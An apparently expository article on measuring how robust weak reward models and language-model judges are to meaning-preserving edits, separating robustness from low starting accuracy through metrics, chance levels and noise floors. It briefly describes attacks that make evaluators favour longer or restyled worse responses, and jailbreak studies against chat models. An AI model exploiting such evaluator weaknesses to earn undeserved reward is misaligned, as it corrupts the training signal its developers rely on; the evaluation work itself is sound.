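# Measuring the robustness of weak evaluators separately from their baseline accuracy

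## Evaluators, attacks and the difficulty of a low starting accuracy

In machine learning, an evaluator is a model that judges the outputs of other models. It may score an answer, choose the better of two answers, or decide whether a text breaks a rule. Developers rely on evaluators because human judgement is slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as answering a patient's question, have no answer key that a program could check. An evaluator is robust if its verdicts stay correct when someone changes its input in a way that should not matter. Researchers usually measure this by comparing accuracy before and after the change. That works well enough for an evaluator that starts at 95% accuracy, but many start much lower, some close to chance. For these evaluators the usual figures can be badly misleading, because they have hardly any accuracy to lose and many of their verdicts would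 change even if the input stayed the same.

### Reward models and language-model judges

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, its score for that response. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, after a person or an automatic check has marked one response in each pair as better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual form of this training, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If two responses have scores r1 and r2, the probability that the first is the better one is

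p = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The margin is the better response's score minus the worse one's, and the evaluator judges the pair correctly when the margin is positive.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses. It can work pairwise, choosing the better of two responses, or pointwise, grading one response alone. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pointwise method in which the judge receives a list of criteria written for the question and answers true or false to each. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, if three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, and the judge finds that the response meets the first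 two, the reward is 5/6, or about 0.83. If a change of wording reverses the verdict on the first criterion, the reward falls to 2/6, or about 0.33.

Pairwise judgement is the easiest kind to measure because there are only two possible verdicts and one is right. A tester can measure pointwise evaluators the same way, by having them score each response separately and checking which score is higher.

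### What depends on the verdicts

Evaluators supply much of the training signal for language models. Malik and colleagues list their uses as reinforcement learning, filtering training data, and choosing the best of several answers from a model. In January 2026 Anthropic described how its Claude models rank possible responses, which the company can use to train later versions.

A model in training shifts toward whatever its evaluator scores highly, so if the evaluator favours an irrelevant feature, such as length or layout, training will tend to produce more of that feature. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that this loop can amplify even small systematic biases. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of irrelevant features by altering a standard set of test pairs for reward models in 28 ways that should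 leave the ranking unchanged, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. One leading reward model reversed its preference after a few words changed. On mathematical items, changing only the format of the final answer could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

A training signal needs more than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that judges giving ratings from 0 to 10 produced better-trained models than true-or-false judges in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they were not consistently more accurate. The finer scale left fewer responses tied. But an evaluator provides a poor training signal on any scale if an irrelevant edit can reverse its judgment.

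Evaluators are also used to grade finished models, where a weak evaluator distorts published results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, which decide whether a response is harmful, with human labels on the outputs of models under attack. When harmful and harmless outputs were equally common, many of the judges performed close to guessing. One judge's accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model produced the outputs. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. The sample was hard to judge because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. Still, the attacks targeted the models and not the judges, so these figures are closer to a starting accuracy than to an evaluator's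 accuracy under attack.

Research judgement is another area where evaluators start with low accuracy. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as labels. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. A test of whether confident wording sways such a judge would start from an evaluator that might be doing little more than guessing.

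### Accuracy, chance and the three families of metric

An item is one case for the evaluator to judge, usually a pair of responses, one of which is labeled "better". The tester runs the evaluator on the same set of items twice, first without an attack and then with one. Clean accuracy (a0) is the share of items the evaluator judges correctly without the attack, and attacked accuracy (a1) is the share it judges correctly under the attack.

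An attack is a change to the input that leaves the right answer unchanged and tends to cause a wrong verdict. Researchers disagree on exactly when an attack has succeeded. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ over whether the model must have judged the original input correctly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, separate three definitions of success: the verdict on the altered input differs from the verdict on the original, is wrong for the altered input, or differs from the right answer to the original. They observe that these definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is highly accurate and the change is small.

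Defining a successful attack by changed verdicts and defining it by errors give different results for a weak evaluator. An evaluator with a clean accuracy of 55% is wrong on 45 of every 100 items before any attack. If an attack corrects one of those wrong verdicts, it counts as a success under the first definition. An attack that leaves the wrong verdict in place counts as a success under the second, although it had no effect.

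The chance level, written c, is the accuracy of random guessing in the given format. It is 50% for balanced pairs, in which the better response comes first half the time. *RewardBench 2* asks the evaluator to find the one right response among four, so c is 25%. One otherwise strong reward model scored 37.2% there on items about following precise instructions, which is about 12 points above chance but would be about 13 points below it on pairs. Balance also matters. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the preferred item came first so often in a pilot set of 250 pairs that always answering "first" would score 95.6%, compared with 50% on balanced pairs.

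Three families of metric compare the clean run with the attacked one: absolute drops, relative drops and flip rates. A flip is a change of verdict on one item between two runs or two versions of the input. For example, an evaluator might judge 80 of 100 pairs correctly in the clean run and 60 under attack, with 25 right verdicts becoming wrong and 5 wrong ones becoming right. The table gives the metric for each family and two closely related metrics.

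| Metric | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | a0 − a1 | 20 percentage points |
| Relative drop | (a0 − a1) / a0 | 20/80 = 25% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | (a0 − a1) / (a0 − c) | 20/30 = 67% |
| Flip rate | items with a changed verdict / all items | 30/100 = 30% |
| Attack success rate | right verdicts turned wrong / right verdicts when clean | 25/80 = 31% |

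All five values describe the same evaluator and attack, yet they range from 20 to 67. The largest expresses the lost accuracy as a share of the evaluator's original above-chance accuracy. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports the complement, the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps, to compare systems with different clean performance.

### The model that guesses

The problem with a low starting accuracy is clearest in an extreme case. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) measures the robustness of image classifiers as the ratio of accuracy on corrupted images to accuracy on clean ones, a1/a0, and considers an untrained model that answers at random. Because this model ignores the image, blur and noise don't change its accuracy. Its ratio is therefore 1, and by this measure it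 is completely robust to every corruption.

Flip rates lead to the opposite error. On balanced pairs, the same random model changes half its verdicts when it guesses again, so a reader who relied on the flip rate would conclude that the model was very fragile.

Laugros and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing robustness scores only between models of similar clean accuracy. This was probably enough in their setting. Their classifiers chose among 100 kinds of object, so chance was about 1%, and an ordinary network reached 73.3% on clean images. A ratio near 1 at that accuracy means the model still recognises most of what it recognised before.

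Pairwise evaluators have much less room above chance, which is 50%. One that falls from 55% to 50% is now no better than chance, yet its ratio is 0.91 and its relative drop is only 9%. One that falls from 95% to 85% has a ratio of 0.89 and looks slightly worse, though it is still 35 points above chance.

The relative drop is still in common use. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), which tests language models on text with typing errors and similar noise, calls it the Robustness Degradation Index, where 0 means no degradation. *AgentPerturb* (2026) uses the same formula for language-model agents that carry out tasks with tools. The formula is less of a problem for agents, because random actions seldom complete a task, so the chance level is close to zero. On a multiple-choice test, though, a model that guesses would have an expected score of 0, which is the best possible score.

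One precaution is to calculate what a guesser would score on the same metric. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) includes such a baseline. The models it tests differ from that baseline by an average of 43.4% on IMDB (film reviews) and 62.9% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions).

### Three questions that one figure confuses

The readings of the guessing model contradict each other because they concern three separate questions: how good the evaluator is, how much the attack changes it, and how good it remains under attack. Clean accuracy, compared with chance, measures the first. Accuracy drops and flip rates are attempts to measure the second. Attacked accuracy, also compared with chance, measures the third.

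Choosing the evaluator whose accuracy drops least under attack can mean choosing the one that makes more mistakes under attack. Besides testing existing reward models, *reWordBench* trained one to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text and compared it with an ordinarily trained model. On safety items, the alterations lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 84.6% to 75.3% and the paraphrase-trained model's from 78.9% to 73.1%. The paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy, 5.8 points against 9.2, but was still the less accurate of the two. On a set of difficult chat items, the ordinary model fell from 70.6% to 54.1% and the paraphrase-trained model from 66.4% to 57.7%. The paraphrase-trained model again lost less accuracy, but this time it was also more accurate under the alterations.

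Tests of other kinds of system show the same separation between accuracy and robustness. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, two models succeeded in 95.00% and 94.00% of clean trials, but in 49.67% and 58.33% of trials under disturbance, respectively. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) took the tasks each agent solved with an honest chart and measured the share it still solved with a misleading one. Across models, the correlation between that share and clean accuracy was −0.07, so clean accuracy was almost no help in predicting robustness. Web tasks are hard to solve by guessing. With pairwise evaluators, guessing alone could produce a correlation, because a weak evaluator that guesses again will lose many of its correct verdicts even without an attack.

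The rule of reporting clean accuracy beside attacked accuracy goes back at least to the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues to testing defences against adversarial examples. Their checklist includes the line "Report clean model accuracy when not under attack" among the points where a failure can invalidate a claim of robustness. They included it because a defence that makes a model much worse at its ordinary task may not be worth having, particularly where attacks are rare. The guessing model supplies another reason. Its clean and attacked accuracy are both 50%, which is no better than chance on that test, but a reader who saw only its ratio of 1 would think it had done very well.

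## What an attack changes, and how each metric registers it

An evaluator that guesses on every item is an extreme case. A more realistic weak evaluator can tell which response is better on some pairs and guesses on the rest. With a simple model of such an evaluator, we can set how much harm an attack does and calculate what each metric would show.

### An evaluator that knows or guesses

Suppose the evaluator knows the right verdict on a share k of the items and guesses on the rest. The pairs are balanced, so half of its guesses are right. Its clean accuracy is

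a0 = k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.5 + k/2.

With k = 0.9 the evaluator scores 95%, and with k = 0.1 it scores 55%. At k = 0.1, 10 of every 55 correct verdicts come from knowledge and the other 45 are lucky guesses. Accuracy counts known and guessed verdicts equally, a long-standing complaint about multiple-choice tests that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) repeats for language models.

Rearranging the formula gives k = 2a0 − 1, which is the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of marking methods, says this score was first published in 1920, for true-or-false questions. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand audiovisual art, uses a general version for any number of options, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. On balanced pairs this equals k. A guesser scores 0 on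 average, and a model that does worse than guessing scores below 0.

The model can predict flips only if we also assume that the evaluator guesses afresh when it sees an item again or in altered form. Half of its guessed verdicts will therefore change between any two runs.

### Erasure and reversal

Suppose an attack affects a share f of the known items and leaves the guessed items as guesses. It could erase the evaluator's knowledge of the affected items, so that the evaluator has to guess. Typing errors might do this by making the decisive line of a proof unreadable. The attack could instead reverse the verdict, so that the evaluator reliably picks the worse response. Padding the worse response might do this to an evaluator that overvalues length.

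The attack affects kf of all items. Under erasure, the evaluator still gets half of these right by chance, so its accuracy falls by kf/2. Under reversal, it gets them all wrong, so its accuracy falls by kf. Before the attack, its accuracy was k/2 above chance. Dividing each drop by k/2 cancels k and gives f for erasure and 2f for reversal.

Flips come from both the attack and guessing. A share (1 − k)/2 of all items are guesses that happened to be right in the clean run, and half of those turn wrong in the next run regardless of the attack. The attack success rate includes these flips.

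| Metric | Erasure | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked accuracy | 0.5 + k(1 − f)/2 | 0.5 + k/2 − kf |
| Absolute drop | kf/2 | kf |
| Relative drop | kf/(1 + k) | 2kf/(1 + k) |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | f | 2f |
| Flip rate, all items | (1 − k + kf)/2 | (1 − k)/2 + kf |
| Attack success rate | (1 − k + 2kf) / (2 + 2k) | (1 − k + 4kf) / (2 + 2k) |

When k is 0, the model guesses at random, and both drops are 0 whatever the attack does. Laugros and colleagues warned about this case. The share of above-chance accuracy lost is then undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0.

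Erasure and reversal often look the same in a single attacked run. Erasing 40% of the known items and reversing 20% of them lower accuracy by the same amount and produce the same number of flips in each direction. Running the attack several times would separate them, because the evaluator judges an erased item correctly about half the time but gets a reversed item wrong every time. In training, erased verdicts add noise to the reward, whereas reversed verdicts consistently reward the worse response, so a model can learn from the error.

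Accuracy below chance is another clue, because in this model erasure can lower the evaluator's accuracy only to 50%, whereas reversing more than half of the known items lowers it further. Reward models have fallen below 50% on *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether they prefer a correct response to one that is merely longer or better formatted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the benchmark pairs each of three styles of the right response with each of three styles of the wrong one, which makes nine pairings. In the easy pairings the right response has the more elaborate style, and in the hard pairings the wrong one does. *RM-Bench* reports an accuracy of 46.6% on the hard pairings, where most of the reward models tested did no better than guessing.

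### The same attack on three evaluators

The next table shows three evaluators under erasure with f = 0.4. All three lose their knowledge of 40% of the items they knew, so they are equally vulnerable by construction.

| | k = 0.9 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 75% | 55% |
| Attacked accuracy | 77% | 65% | 53% |
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 10 points | 2 points |
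| Relative drop | 18.9% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Attack success rate | 21.6% | 30.0% | 44.5% |
| The same rate with no attack | 2.6% | 16.7% | 40.9% |

The weak evaluator looks nine times as robust as the strong one by absolute drop and about five times as robust by relative drop, but only because it had so little skill for the attack to remove. By attack success rate it looks less robust, with a rate more than twice the strong evaluator's. But of the 245 correct verdicts per 1,000 items that become wrong under attack, 225 would also have become wrong in a second clean run.

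Subtracting the rate with no attack from the rate under attack removes the effect of guessing, but the result still depends on how much the evaluator knew at the start. The differences are 18.9, 13.3 and 3.6 percentage points, exactly the same as the relative drops. To recover f, the tester has to divide the extra flips by a quantity that reflects the evaluator's knowledge, such as above-chance accuracy.

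Accuracy drops and flip rates can diverge. *TIVS* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, explains why for questions with two possible answers. The change in accuracy depends on the difference between the number of right answers that turned wrong and the number of wrong answers that turned right, while the flip rate depends on their sum. If the two numbers are equal, accuracy stays the same however many answers changed. *perturber* (2026), a software service that makes meaning-preserving edits to test questions, swapped easily confused words in science questions. This left every model's accuracy almost unchanged, although around fifty answers changed for each model.

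The metrics also diverge when real models of different strength face the same edits. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on French questions after removing accents and apostrophes or adding typing errors. The least accurate model, Gemma-3-4B-it, started at 62.4% and changed 11.5% of its answers under the heavier edits, the most of any model. It lost only 1.3 points of accuracy, because many of the changes turned wrong answers into right ones. Qwen3-8B started at 74.0%, changed 5.9% of its answers and lost 1.8 points. Gemma therefore looks about twice as fragile as Qwen by flips but slightly more robust by absolute drop. Random guessing would score about 33% on this mix of questions, so both models lost between 4% and 5% of their above-chance accuracy. Both drops are small and their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so these results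 do not establish which model is more robust.

In *Are You Sure?* (2023), a user challenges a model's first answer and gives it the chance to change it. Models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. One model's accuracy fell less, again because it started so low on several tasks that it could not drop much further.

### Stable errors

So far every wrong verdict in a clean run has been an unlucky guess. Real evaluators also make mistakes that they repeat every time, for example because they always prefer the longer response. Let w be the share of items that the evaluator judges wrongly in every run. It now guesses on 1 − k − w of the items, and its clean accuracy is

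a0 = 0.5 + (k − w)/2.

Accuracy depends only on the difference between k and w, so very different evaluators can have the same score. An evaluator that is always right on 10% of the items and answers the rest at random scores 55% on average. So does one that is always right on 55% of the items and always wrong on the other 45%. Between two clean runs, the first changes about 45% of its verdicts and the second changes none.

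A tester who looked only at repeatability would strongly prefer the second evaluator, although it makes just as many mistakes. In the extreme case, a judge always picks the first response. It gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same pair in the same order, and it is right half the time if the better response comes first in half the pairs. A single run with a fixed order would not distinguish those correct verdicts from informed ones.

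Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a milder case among 21 language-model judges. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability they measured, 0.992, where 1 is perfect repetition. But when it judged each pair in both orders, it chose one position about 69% of the time, against 50% for a judge with no position bias. Its accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers, was 64.5%, so k − w was only 0.29. This is close to the chance-corrected agreement they calculated for it (0.289, the third lowest of the 21).

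Making an evaluator more stable can add stable errors. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 language models on multiple-choice questions, moving the options through every position in turn. One small model, asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, answered "A" in all four orders, so it was right only when "heat" came first. Across models and tests, more accurate models changed their answers much less often (a rank correlation of −0.95), so stability is some evidence of competence.

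Ok and colleagues then tried a common remedy, which combines a model's answers to each question with the options in a given order and in the reverse order. This reduced the number of answers that changed with the order. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that models got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of those new stable errors, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice before the remedy.

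Stable errors also complicate the measurement of an attack. The evaluator with knowledge on 55% of the items and stable errors on 45% starts only 5 points above chance. If an attack erases 40% of its knowledge and leaves its errors alone, the evaluator guesses on the affected items, and accuracy falls 11 points, from 55% to 44%. The share of above-chance accuracy lost is then 220%, even though f is still 0.4. If the attack also erases 40% of the stable errors, the evaluator guesses correctly on half of those items. Accuracy then falls only to 53%, and the share lost is 40%, which matches f.

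Which of these happens depends on the attack. Random typing errors may disturb right and wrong verdicts alike, but an attack that always favours the worse response should leave wrong verdicts wrong. An evaluator with many stable errors can therefore fall below 50% accuracy through erasure alone, so a score below 50% does not prove reversal. *RM-Bench* provides better evidence of reversal because it uses the same pairs of answers in both its easy and hard pairings. A reward model that does well on the easy pairings and badly on the hard ones is following the style.

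### Graded knowledge and close calls

The know-or-guess model does get one broad pattern right, which is that wrong verdicts change more often than right ones. It predicts this because, stable errors aside, every wrong verdict is a guess and only some of the right ones are. *Are You Sure?* found this pattern in all its models, and *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found it when comparing language models with compressed versions of themselves.

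The sharp division between knowing and guessing is less realistic. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two judges to compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. If the judges either knew or guessed, that average would imply that they guessed on roughly 30% of the pairs and never changed their verdict on the other 70%. But one judge never changed its verdict on only 28% of pairs, and the other on only 34%. On many pairs, just a few of the 50 verdicts differed. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality and shuffled their order, both of which probably added changes, but a judge that only knew or guessed would still not produce so many pairs with just a few changes.

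Critics of the right-minus-wrong score made the same objection about human examinees, who often have partial knowledge. *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models* notes that test takers rarely guess entirely at random, and that partial knowledge improves their chances. An evaluator might have only partial knowledge. If it had a 55% chance of being right on every item, its clean accuracy would be 55%, the same as that of an evaluator that knows 10% of the items and guesses at random on the rest. It would change 49.5% of its verdicts between clean runs instead of 45%, a difference that a small test could easily miss. But none of its verdicts would be secure, and an attack that slightly lowered its probability of being right on every item could take its accuracy below chance.

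Graded knowledge matters because attacks overturn close verdicts first. Yu and colleagues divided each model's correct answers into four equal groups by margin, which in their test was the gap in probability between the model's two most probable answers. Under the heavier edits, the group with the smallest margins contained between 63% and 94% of the answers that turned wrong, depending on the model, compared with the 25% expected if the edits had affected all correct answers equally. *TIVS* gives a mathematical reason for this, which is that an edit cannot overturn a verdict whose margin is larger than the most the edit can move it.

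So f depends on the evaluator as well as the attack. The table of three evaluators uses the same f for all of them to isolate the effect of starting accuracy. In practice, a weak evaluator probably makes more of its correct verdicts by narrow margins, so the same attack will reach a larger share of them. Losing a higher share of its above-chance accuracy would then reflect a real weakness.

An attack that favours the worse response may also influence guesses, since they are an evaluator's closest decisions. Suppose the attack erases 40% of each evaluator's knowledge, as before, but also makes it choose the worse response on 40% of the items where it would have guessed without the attack. Accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, from 75% to 55% and from 55% to 35%. The absolute drop is 20 points for all three evaluators, but the share of above-chance accuracy lost rises from 44% for the strongest to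 400% for the weakest. The share lost stays at 40% for all three only if the attack leaves guesses random, which is more likely when it merely garbles the text.

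## Measurements to take before the attack: accuracy above chance and stability of verdicts

Before the attack, a tester needs to measure whether the evaluator beats chance on the chosen items and how often its verdicts change on unaltered inputs. A weak evaluator's clean accuracy may be only a few points above chance, so a small error in measuring that gap can double the calculated share of above-chance accuracy lost. The rate of verdict changes on unaltered inputs is needed to correct flip rates for verdicts that would have changed without the attack.

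### Setting the chance level

Chance accuracy c is 50% on balanced pairs and 25% in the best-of-four format of *RewardBench 2*. Ties and unbalanced labels make c harder to determine.

Some judges can declare a tie. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) allowed this in a study of how often judges contradict themselves. If the labels contain no ties, the tester has to decide how to score a judge's ties. Suppose a judge is right on 35 of 100 pairs, wrong on 25 and undecided on 40. Its accuracy is 35% if ties count as errors, 55% if each tie earns half a point, and 58% if the tester drops them. Half a point is the best choice for measuring an attack, because it keeps a random guesser's expected score at 50% however often it declares a tie, and keeps every item in the runs with and without the attack. If the tester drops ties, an attack that makes the evaluator undecided on its hardest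 pairs will seem to improve its accuracy.

When some labels are more common than others, an evaluator can score well by always giving the most common one. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), judges decided whether a short text supports the first of two people, the second, or neither. About half of the 3,822 texts had the label "neither", and a quarter had each of the others. Picking each label with equal probability would score 33%. Guessing each label as often as one of the judges used it (55% "neither", 15% and 30% for the others) would score 39%, and always answering "neither" would score 50%. The highest of these figures is the safest value for c, because an evaluator can beat it only by using the text.

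Balancing the labels is simpler. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people marked 5,205 of 6,642 model outputs as harmless, so a judge that called everything harmless would have scored 78% accuracy. The researchers compared judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 outputs, where that judge would score 50%.

### How much accuracy the labels allow

The quality of the labels also limits how accurate an evaluator can be. TASTE, the test of research judgement by Baig and colleagues, takes its labels from ten safety researchers, who scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Each label records one researcher's preference between two proposals. To estimate human accuracy, the team drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the one supplying the label. The proposal with the higher score matched the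 label 77% of the time, over 85 pairs of proposals. They report 83% with a more common method, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

It would be easy to read 77% as the highest score an evaluator could reach. But when two researchers disagree, either of them may be the one who is wrong. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and that the researcher who supplies the label and the one who checks it each find that answer with probability q, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

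q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this equal to 0.77 gives a q of about 0.87. An evaluator that was always right would then match about 87% of the labels, 10 points more than the human checkers did.

The limit can be much lower. Before discussion and without a confidence filter, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which gives a q of about 0.62 by the same calculation. An evaluator that scored 60% on those labels would be close to perfect, though it would look weak against the usual standard of 100%. TASTE avoids most of this problem by keeping only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion and where the two scores differed by at least 2 points.

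The human figure also depends on how long people spend on each item. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about 10 minutes per proposal. A reader on LessWrong, where Baig and colleagues announced the work, doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. In the discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. The 77% agreement therefore reflects fairly quick work by experts, and more time would probably have raised it.

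### Testing whether the evaluator beats chance

The best score on TASTE was 60%, by Anthropic's Fable 5. On 92 pairs that is about 55 correct verdicts, and the usual 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92),

which runs from 50% to 70%. A guesser would get 55 or more right, or 37 or fewer, about 8% of the time. With 56 right, the figure would be about 5%, the conventional limit for a significant result. So a single pair separates an inconclusive result from one that many researchers would accept. The published score averages over two versions of the prompt and both orders of the proposals, so it does not correspond to an exact count, and Baig and colleagues place it narrowly above the range expected from chance.

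Fable 5 also had the highest score of the 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one got 55 or more pairs right. The top score alone is therefore weak evidence that any of the models can do the task.

The same reasoning applies to scores below 50%. The lowest score was about 41%, or 38 correct verdicts. One guesser does that badly about 6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 19 guessers does is about two in three. A score of 41% here is therefore not evidence that a model prefers the worse proposals. To conclude that a model was worse than chance, a tester would need to see 36 or fewer correct verdicts (39%) if they had chosen the model in advance, or about 31 or fewer (34%) if they had picked it for having the lowest score of the 19.

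Other results suggest that Fable 5 has some skill. When it spent more effort on reasoning, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, and a guesser would do that badly less than 2% of the time.

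A likely reason is that models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered the question, something the researchers had been told not to focus on. When the team removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points across models. Dividing a small test into parts makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance, and 17 points is only about three pairs. Still, an overall score near chance can combine real skill on most items with systematic errors on the rest. A tester attacking Fable 5 would learn more from the 74 pairs, where its accuracy can fall about 19 points before reaching chance, than from the full set.

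The number of items needed to detect a given level of skill can be calculated in advance. For balanced pairs and a true accuracy of a, it is approximately

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5)]².

The 1.96 sets the total risk of mistaking a guesser for an evaluator that is better or worse than chance at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects the skill in 80% of cases.

| True accuracy | Pairs needed to tell it from 50% |
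|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

TASTE is therefore large enough to distinguish an accuracy of about 65% from chance. If a model's true accuracy were 60%, a test with 92 pairs would detect that it was above chance a little less than half the time. Averaging over many runs on the same pairs does not solve this, because it removes the randomness in the evaluator's guesses but not in the tester's choice of pairs.

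The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. TASTE builds its 92 pairs from 50 proposals and limits each proposal to ten pairs, which some proposals reach. Without that limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. Even with it, a model that badly misjudges one proposal could get ten pairs wrong, which would lower its accuracy by nearly 11 points. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 50% to 70%, and resampling whole proposals instead of single pairs would give a better interval.

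An evaluator that fails this test may still be slightly better than chance, but the tester cannot safely divide by its above-chance accuracy. Suppose an attack lowered Fable 5's score by 5 points. That would be half of its above-chance accuracy if its clean accuracy were 60%, but a quarter if it were 70%, the top of the interval. If its clean accuracy were 50%, its above-chance accuracy would be zero and the fraction would be undefined.

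### How the choice of items can produce a weak evaluator

Sometimes an evaluator scores near chance because of how the tester selected the items. This probably contributed to the near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four language models, and one method of getting past refusals made up to 10,000 attempts per request. With every method, the great majority of attempts produced nothing harmful, so the researchers used the filter to avoid spending the labelling budget on obvious cases.

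A filter like this can make a good judge look useless. For example, if 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and a judge is right on 90% of each kind, it correctly flags 90 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 90 harmless ones. If people label only those 180 outputs, the labeled set will be balanced. An identical copy of the judge would call all 180 harmful and score 50%, although its accuracy on the full set is 90%.

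The four judges in the study were models other than StrongREJECT, so the effect on them must have been smaller, but judges built for the same task probably share many mistakes. The judges may also have used a stricter definition of harm than the human labellers, who counted partial compliance as harmful even when the instructions would not have worked. Careless labelling is a less likely explanation, because the researchers checked 90 of the labels bought from outside workers and agreed with 95% of them.

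The filter suits the study's main purpose because published success rates for attacks on language models count flagged outputs, so it matters how many flags are false. But the result does not show that these judges would be near chance on an ordinary mixture of refusals and harmful answers. If a tester used the same outputs to measure an attack on the judges themselves, the judges would start with almost no accuracy above chance to lose, and the test would miss any damage to their ability to recognise a plain refusal.

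TASTE may have a milder version of this problem. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write and grade the proposals, keeping the best through several rounds of selection. By the time the researchers read the proposals, this selection had probably removed any difference in quality that a language model could easily detect. Later filters kept pairs in which a researcher saw a clear difference. The remaining pairs are therefore relatively clear to people but may be unusually hard for models.

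Testers can also make items hard on purpose. In 2023 Shen and colleagues published Contrast Instructions, a reward-model test built from instructions that use similar words but need different responses. A good reward model should score each response higher with its own instruction than with the similar one. Reward models trained in the usual way did far worse than people. This is a weakness, but it is only weak evidence of how the same models would rank two ordinary answers to one question. To measure an attack, a tester could mix such items with ordinary ones and report results for the two groups separately.

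### Measuring the noise floor

The second measurement is the noise floor, the share of verdicts that change between two runs with no attack. The simplest way to find it is to repeat the clean run. Many testers skip the repeat because they set the judge's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable one.

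Ayyagari tested whether judges give the same verdicts each time at temperature zero. Four judges, each with a fixed model version, ran on one cloud platform. They compared answers from ten models with a reference answer, making each judgement ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and the least stable judge changed nearly 10%. The study did not isolate the cause, but Ayyagari suspects that the platform groups requests differently each time, which can slightly alter the arithmetic inside the model.

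The changes were concentrated in a few items. Among items where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, its flip rate was about 40%, which implies that it gave the same verdict all ten times on roughly seven items in eight. This instability was almost invisible in its overall results, and the same models filled the top few places in the ranking in all ten runs. A tester who repeated the clean run and compared only the two accuracy figures could easily miss the changed verdicts.

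Yagubyan's two judges ran at the default temperature of 1 and were less stable. On average, 13.6% of their verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. The flip rate between two runs can be higher. If a judge gives its less common verdict with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either run could be the unusual one. For p = 0.05 this is 9.5%, almost twice p, and for p = 0.5 it is 50%, the same as p. Because p varies between pairs, the 13.6% average corresponds to a noise floor between about 14% and 24%. Testers who compare noise floors from different studies need to check which definition each study uses.

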